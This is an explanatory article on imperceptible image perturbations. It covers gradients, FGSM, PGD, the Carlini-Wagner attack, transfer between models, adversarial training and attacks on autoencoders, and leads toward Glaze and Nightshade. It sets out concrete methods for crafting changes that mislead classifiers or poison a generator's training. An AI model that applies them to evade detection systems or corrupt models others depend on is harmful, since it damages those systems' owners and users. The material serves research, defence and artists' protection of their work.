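# Imperceptible image perturbations: how they mislead classifiers and image generators, and how Glaze and Nightshade use them

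## What does an image model see, and what is an imperceptible perturbation?

An imperceptible image perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values that people hardly notice but that leads a neural network to treat the image as something else. Researchers first studied such changes as a security weakness of image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "bus" to a photograph. Image owners have since used this weakness to protect their pictures. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to alter a picture before releasing it so that a face-recognition service, a scraper collecting training data or an image generator fails on it. Two such tools, Glaze and Nightshade, came from a group at the University of Chicago in 2023. Artists apply Glaze to their work to stop image generators from imitating their style. Nightshade corrupts what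 a generator learns about a subject such as "dog".

### Pixels, scores and features

A colour image reaches a network as an array of numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. Image files usually store each amount as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is then 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) used this size for the network that turned computer vision towards deep learning. Apart from resizing, cropping and subtracting an average, the network received the raw colour values. It has to detect outlines and objects from these numbers alone, and a change in any of them enters the computation whether or not a person could see it.

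A classifier is a function of this list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as F(x) = y, where x is the image and y holds one number per label (the 2012 network had 1,000 labels). The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A final step, the softmax, rescales the logits to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The label with the largest number is the classifier's answer. Training sets the parameters of F, 60 million of them in the 2012 network, and F stays fixed after that.

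An image classifier turns pixels into label scores through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In the 2012 network, five layers pass small filters over the picture and three more combine the results. The last list before the label scores has 4,096 entries. Researchers call these intermediate numbers features, and the part of a network that produces them a feature extractor or encoder. An image's 4,096 features can serve as the coordinates of a point in a feature space. Krizhevsky and his co-authors took five test images and found the training images whose points were nearest to each. These neighbours mostly showed the same kind of thing as the test image.

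Two images can be close in feature space without having similar pixel values, and vice versa. Shifting a photograph of a picket fence a few pixels to the left changes many of its pixel values but barely changes its features. A perturbation is meant to do the reverse, changing the features a lot while leaving every pixel value nearly the same.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Finding such a change requires knowing how the network's output responds to each colour value. Suppose someone raises the red value of one pixel very slightly and measures how steeply the score for "dog" rises or falls. Repeating this for all 150,528 values gives a list of slopes, called the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. In practice, backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all the slopes together in one backward pass.

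*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) interprets the size of each slope as a guide to which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most, and uses it to map which parts of a photograph provide evidence for a label. The sign of the slope gives the direction in which to change a pixel value, brighter or darker. Training uses the same kind of slopes to adjust the parameters while the images stay fixed, whereas computing a perturbation adjusts the image while the parameters stay fixed. Because the score is a strongly curved function of the pixels, the slopes are exact only at the image where they are computed, so many perturbation methods take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

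Instead of changing a label's score, one can look for the pixel change that moves an image's features towards those of another picture, as Glaze does. This is possible because distance in feature space also has a gradient with respect to the pixels.

### How small is small?

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of positive or negative numbers, one for each colour value in an image x. Adding δ to x gives the altered image x + δ, which is an adversarial example if someone chose δ so that a trained model misreads the result. The definition needs a limit on δ, because anyone can turn a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat by replacing every pixel. This limit, called the perturbation budget and often written ε, is the maximum distance between x and x + δ. Researchers have to choose how to measure that distance, and their choice determines which kinds of change are allowed.

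The simplest measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single colour value, however many values change. Research on classifiers often sets this limit at 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image may change at once. With 17 options for each value, the number of different images within the limit has about 185,000 digits (fewer where values are already close to 0 or 255). Finding a useful change among them takes something like a gradient.

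Euclidean length, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value in the image changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 12.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. Turning a black square of seven by seven pixels white gives nearly the same length, 12.1, but anybody would see the change. A Euclidean budget of 12.2 allows both perturbations, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes the white square.

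Like Euclidean length, L∞ can give the same size to two changes that look different. For example, raising every value by 8 makes the picture slightly brighter, while alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 8 covers it with a fine grain. Carlini and Wagner use these measures as reasonable approximations, but concede that none matches human judgement of similarity perfectly.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is an attempt to come closer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, start from the familiar case of blur, which spoils a picture for a viewer while its Euclidean distance from the original stays small. Their measure compares features instead of pixels. Both images pass through a network that someone has already trained for another purpose, typically classification. At several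 layers, the procedure takes the features at each position in the image, scales them to a common length, multiplies each kind of feature by a weight and squares the differences between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²)

Here ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the scaled features of the two images at layer l, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

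LPIPS takes its weights from human judgments. In the main experiment, participants saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. The dataset holds about 484,000 of these choices. Euclidean distance agreed with them 63.2 per cent of the time, features from three classification networks agreed 67.0 to 68.9 per cent of the time before any weights were fitted, and people agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. The features are therefore a modest improvement, closing about a third to a half of the gap between Euclidean distance and human agreement. In a second, much smaller test, participants said whether two patches were the same. The distortions included blur, noise, warping, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but not perturbations optimised to mislead a model. A low LPIPS value is therefore some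 evidence that people will overlook such a perturbation, but it cannot replace testing the perturbation on people.

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) nevertheless chose LPIPS for the budget in *Glaze*, because it tracks what viewers notice better than the older measures do. Their usual limit is 0.05, which has no fixed equivalent in brightness levels because the amount a given pixel can change within it depends on the picture and on the pattern of the change.

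### Inside a latent diffusion model

Image generators turn words into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that does most of its processing on a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion, the openly available generator used in much of the research on perturbations, follows this design. According to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), so did almost all leading models at the time.

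An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. With a reduction factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, each holding a short list of numbers. Rombach and colleagues tried factors from 1 (no reduction) to 32. They train the encoder and decoder together so that the decoded image looks like the original, and they can then reuse the pair for any number of generators.

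These generators compress images because most of the bits in an image describe detail that nobody perceives, and a generator working directly on pixels uses much of its computation on that detail. The encoder discards much of it, so a perturbation meant for one of these generators has to be faint to a viewer and still change what the encoder keeps.

The denoiser learns from captioned images. For each one, the training program computes the latent, adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength, and has the denoiser predict that noise from the noisy latent, the noise strength and the caption. Training reduces the average of

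‖n − n̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where n is the noise the program added, n̂ is the denoiser's prediction, zₜ is the noisy latent at strength t, and c is the caption in numerical form. A separate text encoder produces c. The caption acts on the image through a mechanism called cross-attention: for every position in the grid, the denoiser computes how relevant each part of the text is and mixes in information from the text in those proportions. What the denoiser comes to associate with the word "dog" therefore depends on the latents of the pictures whose captions contain it. The pixels matter only through the encoder.

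To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. Given a prompt such as "a corgi on the moon", the denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes some of it. The program repeats this step many times until the latent is clean, and the decoder then turns it into the finished image in one pass. The only inputs to this process are text and random numbers, so a perturbation in somebody's artwork can affect it only indirectly.

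### Training, fine-tuning and editing

One route is training a base model, the general-purpose generator from which most others are built. According to Shan and colleagues, models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on 500 million to 5 billion images scraped from the web with their captions, and training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU hours and cost about $600,000. (A GPU is the type of processor used to train neural networks.) Because starting over is expensive, developers often continue training an existing model on newly collected images. They made versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion from earlier versions in this way.

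Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller scale, with a narrow aim. To imitate an illustrator's style, someone can download a base model and train it a little longer on that illustrator's work, with the illustrator's name in the captions. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues report that as few as 20 pieces are enough and that the process took 18.3 minutes on average on a GTX 1080, an inexpensive consumer graphics card. The model learns to associate the name with the features the pieces share, and can then draw new subjects in that style. This style mimicry works even for artists whose work barely appeared in the base model's training data.

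A trained generator can edit a single image without further training. The user gives it a picture and asks for a change, such as filling in a masked area (inpainting) or repainting the scene as a watercolour. The encoder turns the picture into a latent, and the denoiser works from that latent. PhotoGuard, a protective tool from the same period as Glaze, adds perturbations to photographs to make this kind of editing fail.

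### Acting at use and acting at training

A perturbation can mislead a trained model when someone gives it the perturbed image, as in the classifier attacks and PhotoGuard, or it can mislead a model that is trained on the image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls the first kind of attack evasion and the second poisoning.

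A perturbation that acts when a model is used has to work on only one image and one model, and it does not change how the model handles other inputs. One that acts during training has to influence the model despite all the other images in the training set. Any effect it has is stored in the model's parameters and appears later in pictures the model generates from ordinary prompts. The perturbation also has to be added before training, often without knowing which model will be trained on the image. Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey that an image's owner cannot adjust the perturbation after release, whereas anyone who downloads the image can compress it, resize it or try to clean it before training.

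Glaze and Nightshade both affect models during training. Glaze takes effect when someone fine-tunes a model on an artist's pictures, and Nightshade when a developer trains or updates a base model that many people will use.

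## How can a tiny change fool a classifier, and why does it fool other classifiers too?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the 2012 ImageNet network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a label they chose. The paper shows a random selection of the changed pictures, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". Over 64 pictures, the root-mean-square change in colour values averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 levels out of 255. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

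Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a root mean square of about 0.06 reduced small networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 per cent of them still got the right label. The direction of a change, meaning its pattern of lighter and darker pixels, therefore matters much more than its size.

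The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with a confidence (softmax output) of 57.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the colour values by the equivalent of one level out of 255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with a confidence of 99.3 per cent.

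### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the panda perturbation in a single step. They called the formula the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. J is the loss, which training is designed to reduce. It is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one slope for each colour value, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative.

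The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and obtains all the slopes in one backward pass. The attacker then raises every colour value with a positive slope by ε and lowers every value with a negative slope by ε. If a pixel's red value has a slope of 0.3 and its blue value has a slope of −0.002, the red goes up by ε and the blue goes down by the same ε. The size of the slopes doesn't matter because an L∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss is a straight-line function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget raises it more. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step, which makes the label more likely.

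On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9 per cent. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. This ε is a quarter of the full brightness range, so the change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

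### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x, where w is the list of weights. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. If every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the corresponding weight, every term in this sum is positive, and the score rises by

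ε · m · n

where n is the number of colour values and m is the average absolute weight.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every value by one level out of 255 moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier chooses between two labels and converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 3 means 95 per cent confidence in the first label. Subtracting 5.9 leaves −2.9, which means 95 per cent confidence in the second.

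If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015 (a little more if some weights are much larger than others). The confidence stays at 95 per cent. The two perturbations have the same L∞ size and the same Euclidean length, but the one with matching signs has 388 times the effect (388 is the square root of 150,528).

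The advantage of matching signs grows with the number of inputs. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so with the same average weight, a sign-matched change of one level to every value moves the score by 0.03. This is one reason experiments on digits need much larger perturbation budgets than experiments on photographs. The weights may well be smaller when there are more inputs. But even if they shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, the effect of a sign-matched perturbation still grows as √n, while the effect of a random one stays the same.

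For a truly linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, and to a person it looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

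### Repeating the step

A larger single step fools a deep network only slightly more often. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for values of ε from 2 to 32. One would expect this if the slopes at the original image are of little use for predicting the loss further away.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

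xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back inside the budget if the step has left it. For an L∞ budget the projection only has to clip each colour value. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a randomly chosen image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
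3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every value to within ε of the original, and to the range that an image file allows.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and his co-authors used ε = 8 levels, α = 2 levels and either 7 or 20 steps. If a red value has risen from 120 to 127 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 129 to 128. Seven steps can cover 14 levels, so a value can reach one edge of its range, or reverse direction when its slope changes sign.

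A search that only goes uphill can stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at distinct perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry's group conjectures that other gradient-based methods will not find much better perturbations than PGD, but acknowledges that isolated higher peaks may exist.

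### Putting a price on the change

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the largest effect. One can also fix the effect and look for the smallest perturbation, which is what Szegedy and his co-authors did in 2013. The task is then to minimise the distance between x and x + δ, on condition that the classifier gives x + δ the target label t. Optimisation methods handle that condition badly, because the label stays the same over most small changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy's group before them, replace the condition with a penalty. They minimise

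‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the perturbation under the chosen measure. The function f shows how far the classifier is from giving the target label, and c sets how much that counts against size. The version of f that they settled on works with the logits, the raw scores before the softmax, written Z:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Suppose the target is "dog", and the logits are 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and lower for every other class. Then f is 8 − 5 = 3, and it falls to zero when the logit for "dog" matches the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f can't fall any further, so the rest of the search only shrinks δ. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

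In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant c was below 0.1, because shrinking δ outweighed changing the label. When c was above 1, the attack always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is often the best choice. They look for it by binary search, running 10,000 gradient steps for each candidate.

The choice of f also affects the size of the perturbation, which varied by a factor of three across the seven functions they tried. Cross-entropy, the loss earlier researchers had suggested most often, did worst. Its slope is tiny around a confidently labelled image and far steeper near the adversarial example, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

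On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels, FGSM made the classifier give the target label 2 per cent of the time. An iterated version of FGSM succeeded 99 per cent of the time with an average L∞ change of 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner method always succeeded, with an average change of 0.006, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. FGSM does so badly here because it takes only one step, and forcing one specific label out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any mistake.

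A penalty works with any distance measure that has a gradient. LPIPS has a gradient, but it has no equivalent of clipping each colour value. Glaze and Nightshade both use a penalty to limit LPIPS.

### Why do such directions exist?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of possible images. The pockets would be so small that ordinary test images almost never fall into one, but every image would have one close by, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. This would explain how a network can do well on test images and still misclassify images that are nearly identical to them. But a perturbation would then have to hit a very precise spot, and there is no obvious reason why two separately trained networks should have their pockets in the same places.

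Goodfellow and colleagues checked the first point by moving an image steadily along the FGSM direction. Once the wrong label appeared, it stayed over a wide range of ε. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) compares several explanations and likewise counts the finding that adversarial examples fill dense regions, rather than isolated points, as evidence against the pocket explanation.

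Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed nearly the opposite cause, that networks are too close to linear. Designers prefer components that respond linearly because they make networks easier to train, so the sum in the worked example also applies, at least roughly, to deep networks. Networks that learn the same task from similar data should resemble the same linear classifier, so they should be vulnerable to changes in the same directions and give the same wrong answers.

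They tested this with perturbations computed on a deep network. When the deep network and a one-layer linear classifier both mislabelled an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its response fades with distance from a stored point, the figure was 54.3 per cent. That is still well above chance with ten possible digits, so linearity probably explains part of the agreement but not all of it. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that it explains a significant share.

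*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a great number of exactly linear pieces, and the paper counts how many of them a straight path through the space of images crosses. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. Instead, they lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. The result does rule out the strict version, but a path can cross many short pieces that all slope in much the same direction. Carlini and Wagner found something like this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the target class's logit changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version (a correlation above 0.9).

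Other researchers offer an explanation based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose images were random points with 150,528 coordinates, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier got 1 per cent of them wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then guarantees that at least 99 per cent of all points lie within about 4.65 of a mistake, whatever the shape of the region of mistakes. That distance is tiny compared with a typical point's distance from the centre, which is about 388. A step of the same length in a random direction would leave the error rate at about 1 per cent.

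Real photographs do not follow a bell curve, which limits what this calculation can explain. Theorists are still working out when nearby mistakes must exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim in its title about the family of networks that includes the 2012 ImageNet classifier. The geometric argument also does little to explain transfer, because it shows that each classifier makes some mistake close to almost every image, but not why two classifiers would make the same one.

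### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the images themselves. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the worst allowed δ is added to each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong class.

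An invented example shows how such a feature could arise. Suppose one clearly visible property averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign identifies the animal correctly 84 per cent of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 faint, independent properties that each average +0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with the same standard deviation. Their sum averages +300 for dogs and −300 for cats, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely mainly on the sum. Lowering every property by 0.06 changes a typical dog's sum from +300 to −300 but hardly changes the visible property.

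Ilyas and his co-authors tested whether real photographs contain such patterns by training a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. They took an image from CIFAR-10, say a dog, and picked another class, say "cat". They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network label the picture "cat", and stored the picture under that label, though it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

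When they chose the new labels at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary test images right. A network trained on the original data got 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. In another version, they replaced each class with one fixed alternative, so that, for example, every dog image was labelled "cat". A network that had learned from visible shapes would label real dogs "cat" and score below chance. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned to recognise real cats from perturbations that people can barely see.

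The perturbations might also have slightly altered the visible features, and the new network might have learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh could get a small amount of accuracy this way when the labels were random. But when each class is always given the same wrong label, visible features point to the wrong answer, so they can't explain the network's accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran found a more serious limit by constructing perturbations that mislead one network but do not transfer to others and cannot teach a new network to classify well. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be quirks of a single network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause.

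If their account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between networks that have learned the same non-robust features. To check this, they trained networks of five designs on mislabelled images whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

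The linear and feature accounts are compatible. The linear sum explains how thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Non-robust features explain why training produces weights that respond to those changes, and why separately trained networks end up with similar weights.

### Training on adversarial examples

If ordinary training rewards a network for relying on fragile patterns, one remedy is to perturb the training images so that those patterns stop helping. Mądry and colleagues state the goal of this adversarial training as

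min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss (the inner maximum). It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

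On CIFAR-10, their network reached 95.2 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD within 8 levels. They called this a significant gain but "still far from satisfactory". Later networks have improved on this 2017 result. The lower accuracy on unaltered images fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, since a network that can no longer use non-robust features loses information that predicts the label.

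The perturbations used in training have to be strong. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on them from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. But Mądry's group later found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network trained this way can learn to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and still have no resistance to PGD.

Weak tests have also made other defences look better than they were. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, appeared to cut the success of known attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the logits about 100 times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded most of the gradients to zero, and attacks that relied on those gradients failed. Their own attack, which works with the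 logits, succeeded every time.

### From one classifier to another

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their first paper. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks, two of different sizes on one half and a third on the other. They then perturbed the test images just enough to make one network misclassify all of them, and tested the other two networks on these images. They repeated the test with the same perturbations enlarged from a root mean square of about 0.06 to 0.1.

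| Network tested | Error, smallest perturbation | Error, enlarged perturbation | Error, random noise of the enlarged size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used to compute the perturbation | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different size, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same size, other training images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation that misleads one network moves the image just past that network's boundary between two labels. Another network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the image often stays on the correct side of it. A larger perturbation in the same direction crosses both boundaries far more often. Carlini and Wagner push images further by raising a constant, κ. When κ is high, examples computed on an undefended network also mislead a distilled one. Perturbations that transfer therefore tend to be more visible, which matters for any tool that has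 to keep its changes faint.

Because perturbations transfer between models, an attacker can attack a model whose parameters are secret. They compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can download or train, and give the altered image to the target. If the attacker can query the target, they can also train the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs.

A perturbation computed on a single surrogate may exploit that model's peculiarities. Attackers therefore often use an ensemble, a set of several surrogates. They add up the surrogates' losses and look for one δ that misleads them all, hoping it will also mislead an unknown target. How much this helps depends on how much the models differ. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve MNIST networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Perturbations computed on all twelve gave the combined classifier an error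 rate of 91.1 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for perturbations computed on one. The other eleven added little because they had learned nearly the same thing.

Adversarial training weakens transfer. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent when they computed the perturbations on the network itself, to 64.2 per cent when they used a separately trained copy that had also received adversarial training, and only to 86.0 per cent when they used a copy that had received ordinary training. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network exploit fragile patterns that an adversarially trained network has learned not to rely on, so they have little effect on it.

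Something similar happens when two networks have learned different tasks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of training a network on images. Supervised networks learn to predict labels, contrastive networks learn to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling networks learn to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion networks learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues added a simple linear classifier to each network so that it could label CIFAR-10 images, then tested adversarial examples from each network on the others.

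How well perturbations transferred between networks depended much more on training method than on architecture. They transferred well between three supervised networks with quite different architectures, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. In a related test, perturbations that sharply raised the supervised loss had little effect on the contrastive loss, and vice versa.

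Li and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, training networks in all four ways on images containing only non-robust features taken from a supervised network. For each way, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful mainly under the kind of training that produced them.

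The measurements support the claim that these features predict labels well for a supervised classifier and much less well for a network with another objective. That claim is narrower than the one in their title, which denies that the features are "real". It does not contradict the experiment with mislabelled images, because both the old and the new network there were supervised. For a perturbation to transfer, then, the surrogate should have learned a task similar to the target's. The encoder of a latent diffusion model learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, so a perturbation that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon may leave that encoder's output almost unchanged.

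## How do such perturbations act on image generators?

A perturbation computed on a classifier does little to an image generator. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) altered photographs to mislead Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and then had a latent diffusion model learn a subject from them. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as the features of two sets of images become less alike. The FID between the generated pictures and real photographs was 55.2 when the model learned from clean photographs and 56.9 when it learned from the altered ones. Perturbations computed on the diffusion model, with the same limit on their size, raised it to 186.

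The classifier perturbations had more effect on a second measure, precision, which is the share of generated pictures whose features fall among those of the real ones. They lowered precision from 0.55 to 0.31, while the perturbations computed on the diffusion model lowered it to 0.04.

### A target without labels

A classifier's answer changes completely once a different class's logit becomes the largest, whereas a generator's output can change by degrees. The picture may be a little blurred, oddly textured or halfway to another picture, so researchers have to decide how bad it must be before they call the attack a success.

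The encoder of a latent diffusion model also has to keep enough detail for the decoder to rebuild the picture, whereas a classifier can discard everything that doesn't help it choose a label. Stable Diffusion's encoder produces a 64 by 64 latent with four numbers per position, or 16,384 in all. To make one picture's latent resemble another's, a perturbation has to change thousands of these numbers in a coordinated way.

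### Early attacks on autoencoders

The encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model together form an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter an image slightly so that an autoencoder would reconstruct a completely different one. They first searched for a perturbation that brought the output closer to the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They had more success with the latent, minimising

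Δ(zₐ, zₜₐᵣ) + C · ‖δ‖

where zₐ is the latent of the altered image, zₜₐᵣ is the latent of the target image, Δ is the distance between them, and C sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. This is a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's, with the constant on the other term. In a variational autoencoder, the type that latent diffusion models commonly use, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent number instead of a single value. For these networks Δ was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

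The three researchers ran the attack on 25 pairs of original and target images, with 100 values of C for each pair, and recorded how far the input had moved from the original and how close the output had come to the target. They did not look for the smallest perturbation that works, because the attack has no clear point of success. The images were MNIST digits and photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. Perturbations of the size that misleads classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. With larger perturbations, similarity to the target grew roughly in proportion to the distortion, until the two latents matched. By tuning C by hand, the researchers could find compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

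They then ran the same test on classifiers and found the sudden jump that the autoencoders lacked. The jump disappeared when they plotted logits instead of probabilities. If a growing perturbation moves the gap between two logits steadily from −3 to 3, for example, the probability of the wrong label rises from 5 to 95 per cent, and half of that rise happens in the middle third of the movement. Classifiers and autoencoders therefore respond to a perturbation in much the same gradual way, but the softmax, a final step that autoencoders lack, makes the classifier's response look sudden.

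Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, were more successful. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a harmless-looking picture, and the receiver's decoder turns its latent into something else. The researchers tried three attacks:

- attach a classifier to the encoder and mislead that classifier
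- bring the decoded picture closer to a target picture
- bring the latent closer to the target's latent

On 100 SVHN images with a picture of a zero as the target, matching latents produced about 85 convincing zeros, and attacking the decoded picture directly produced about 5. The two methods did equally well on MNIST, and attacking the decoded picture did slightly better on photographs of faces. Direct attacks on the output can therefore work better than Tabacof and his co-authors found, but they are slower because the decoder has to run at every step. Making 1,000 altered MNIST digits took 734 seconds by attacking the decoded picture and 236 seconds by matching latents.

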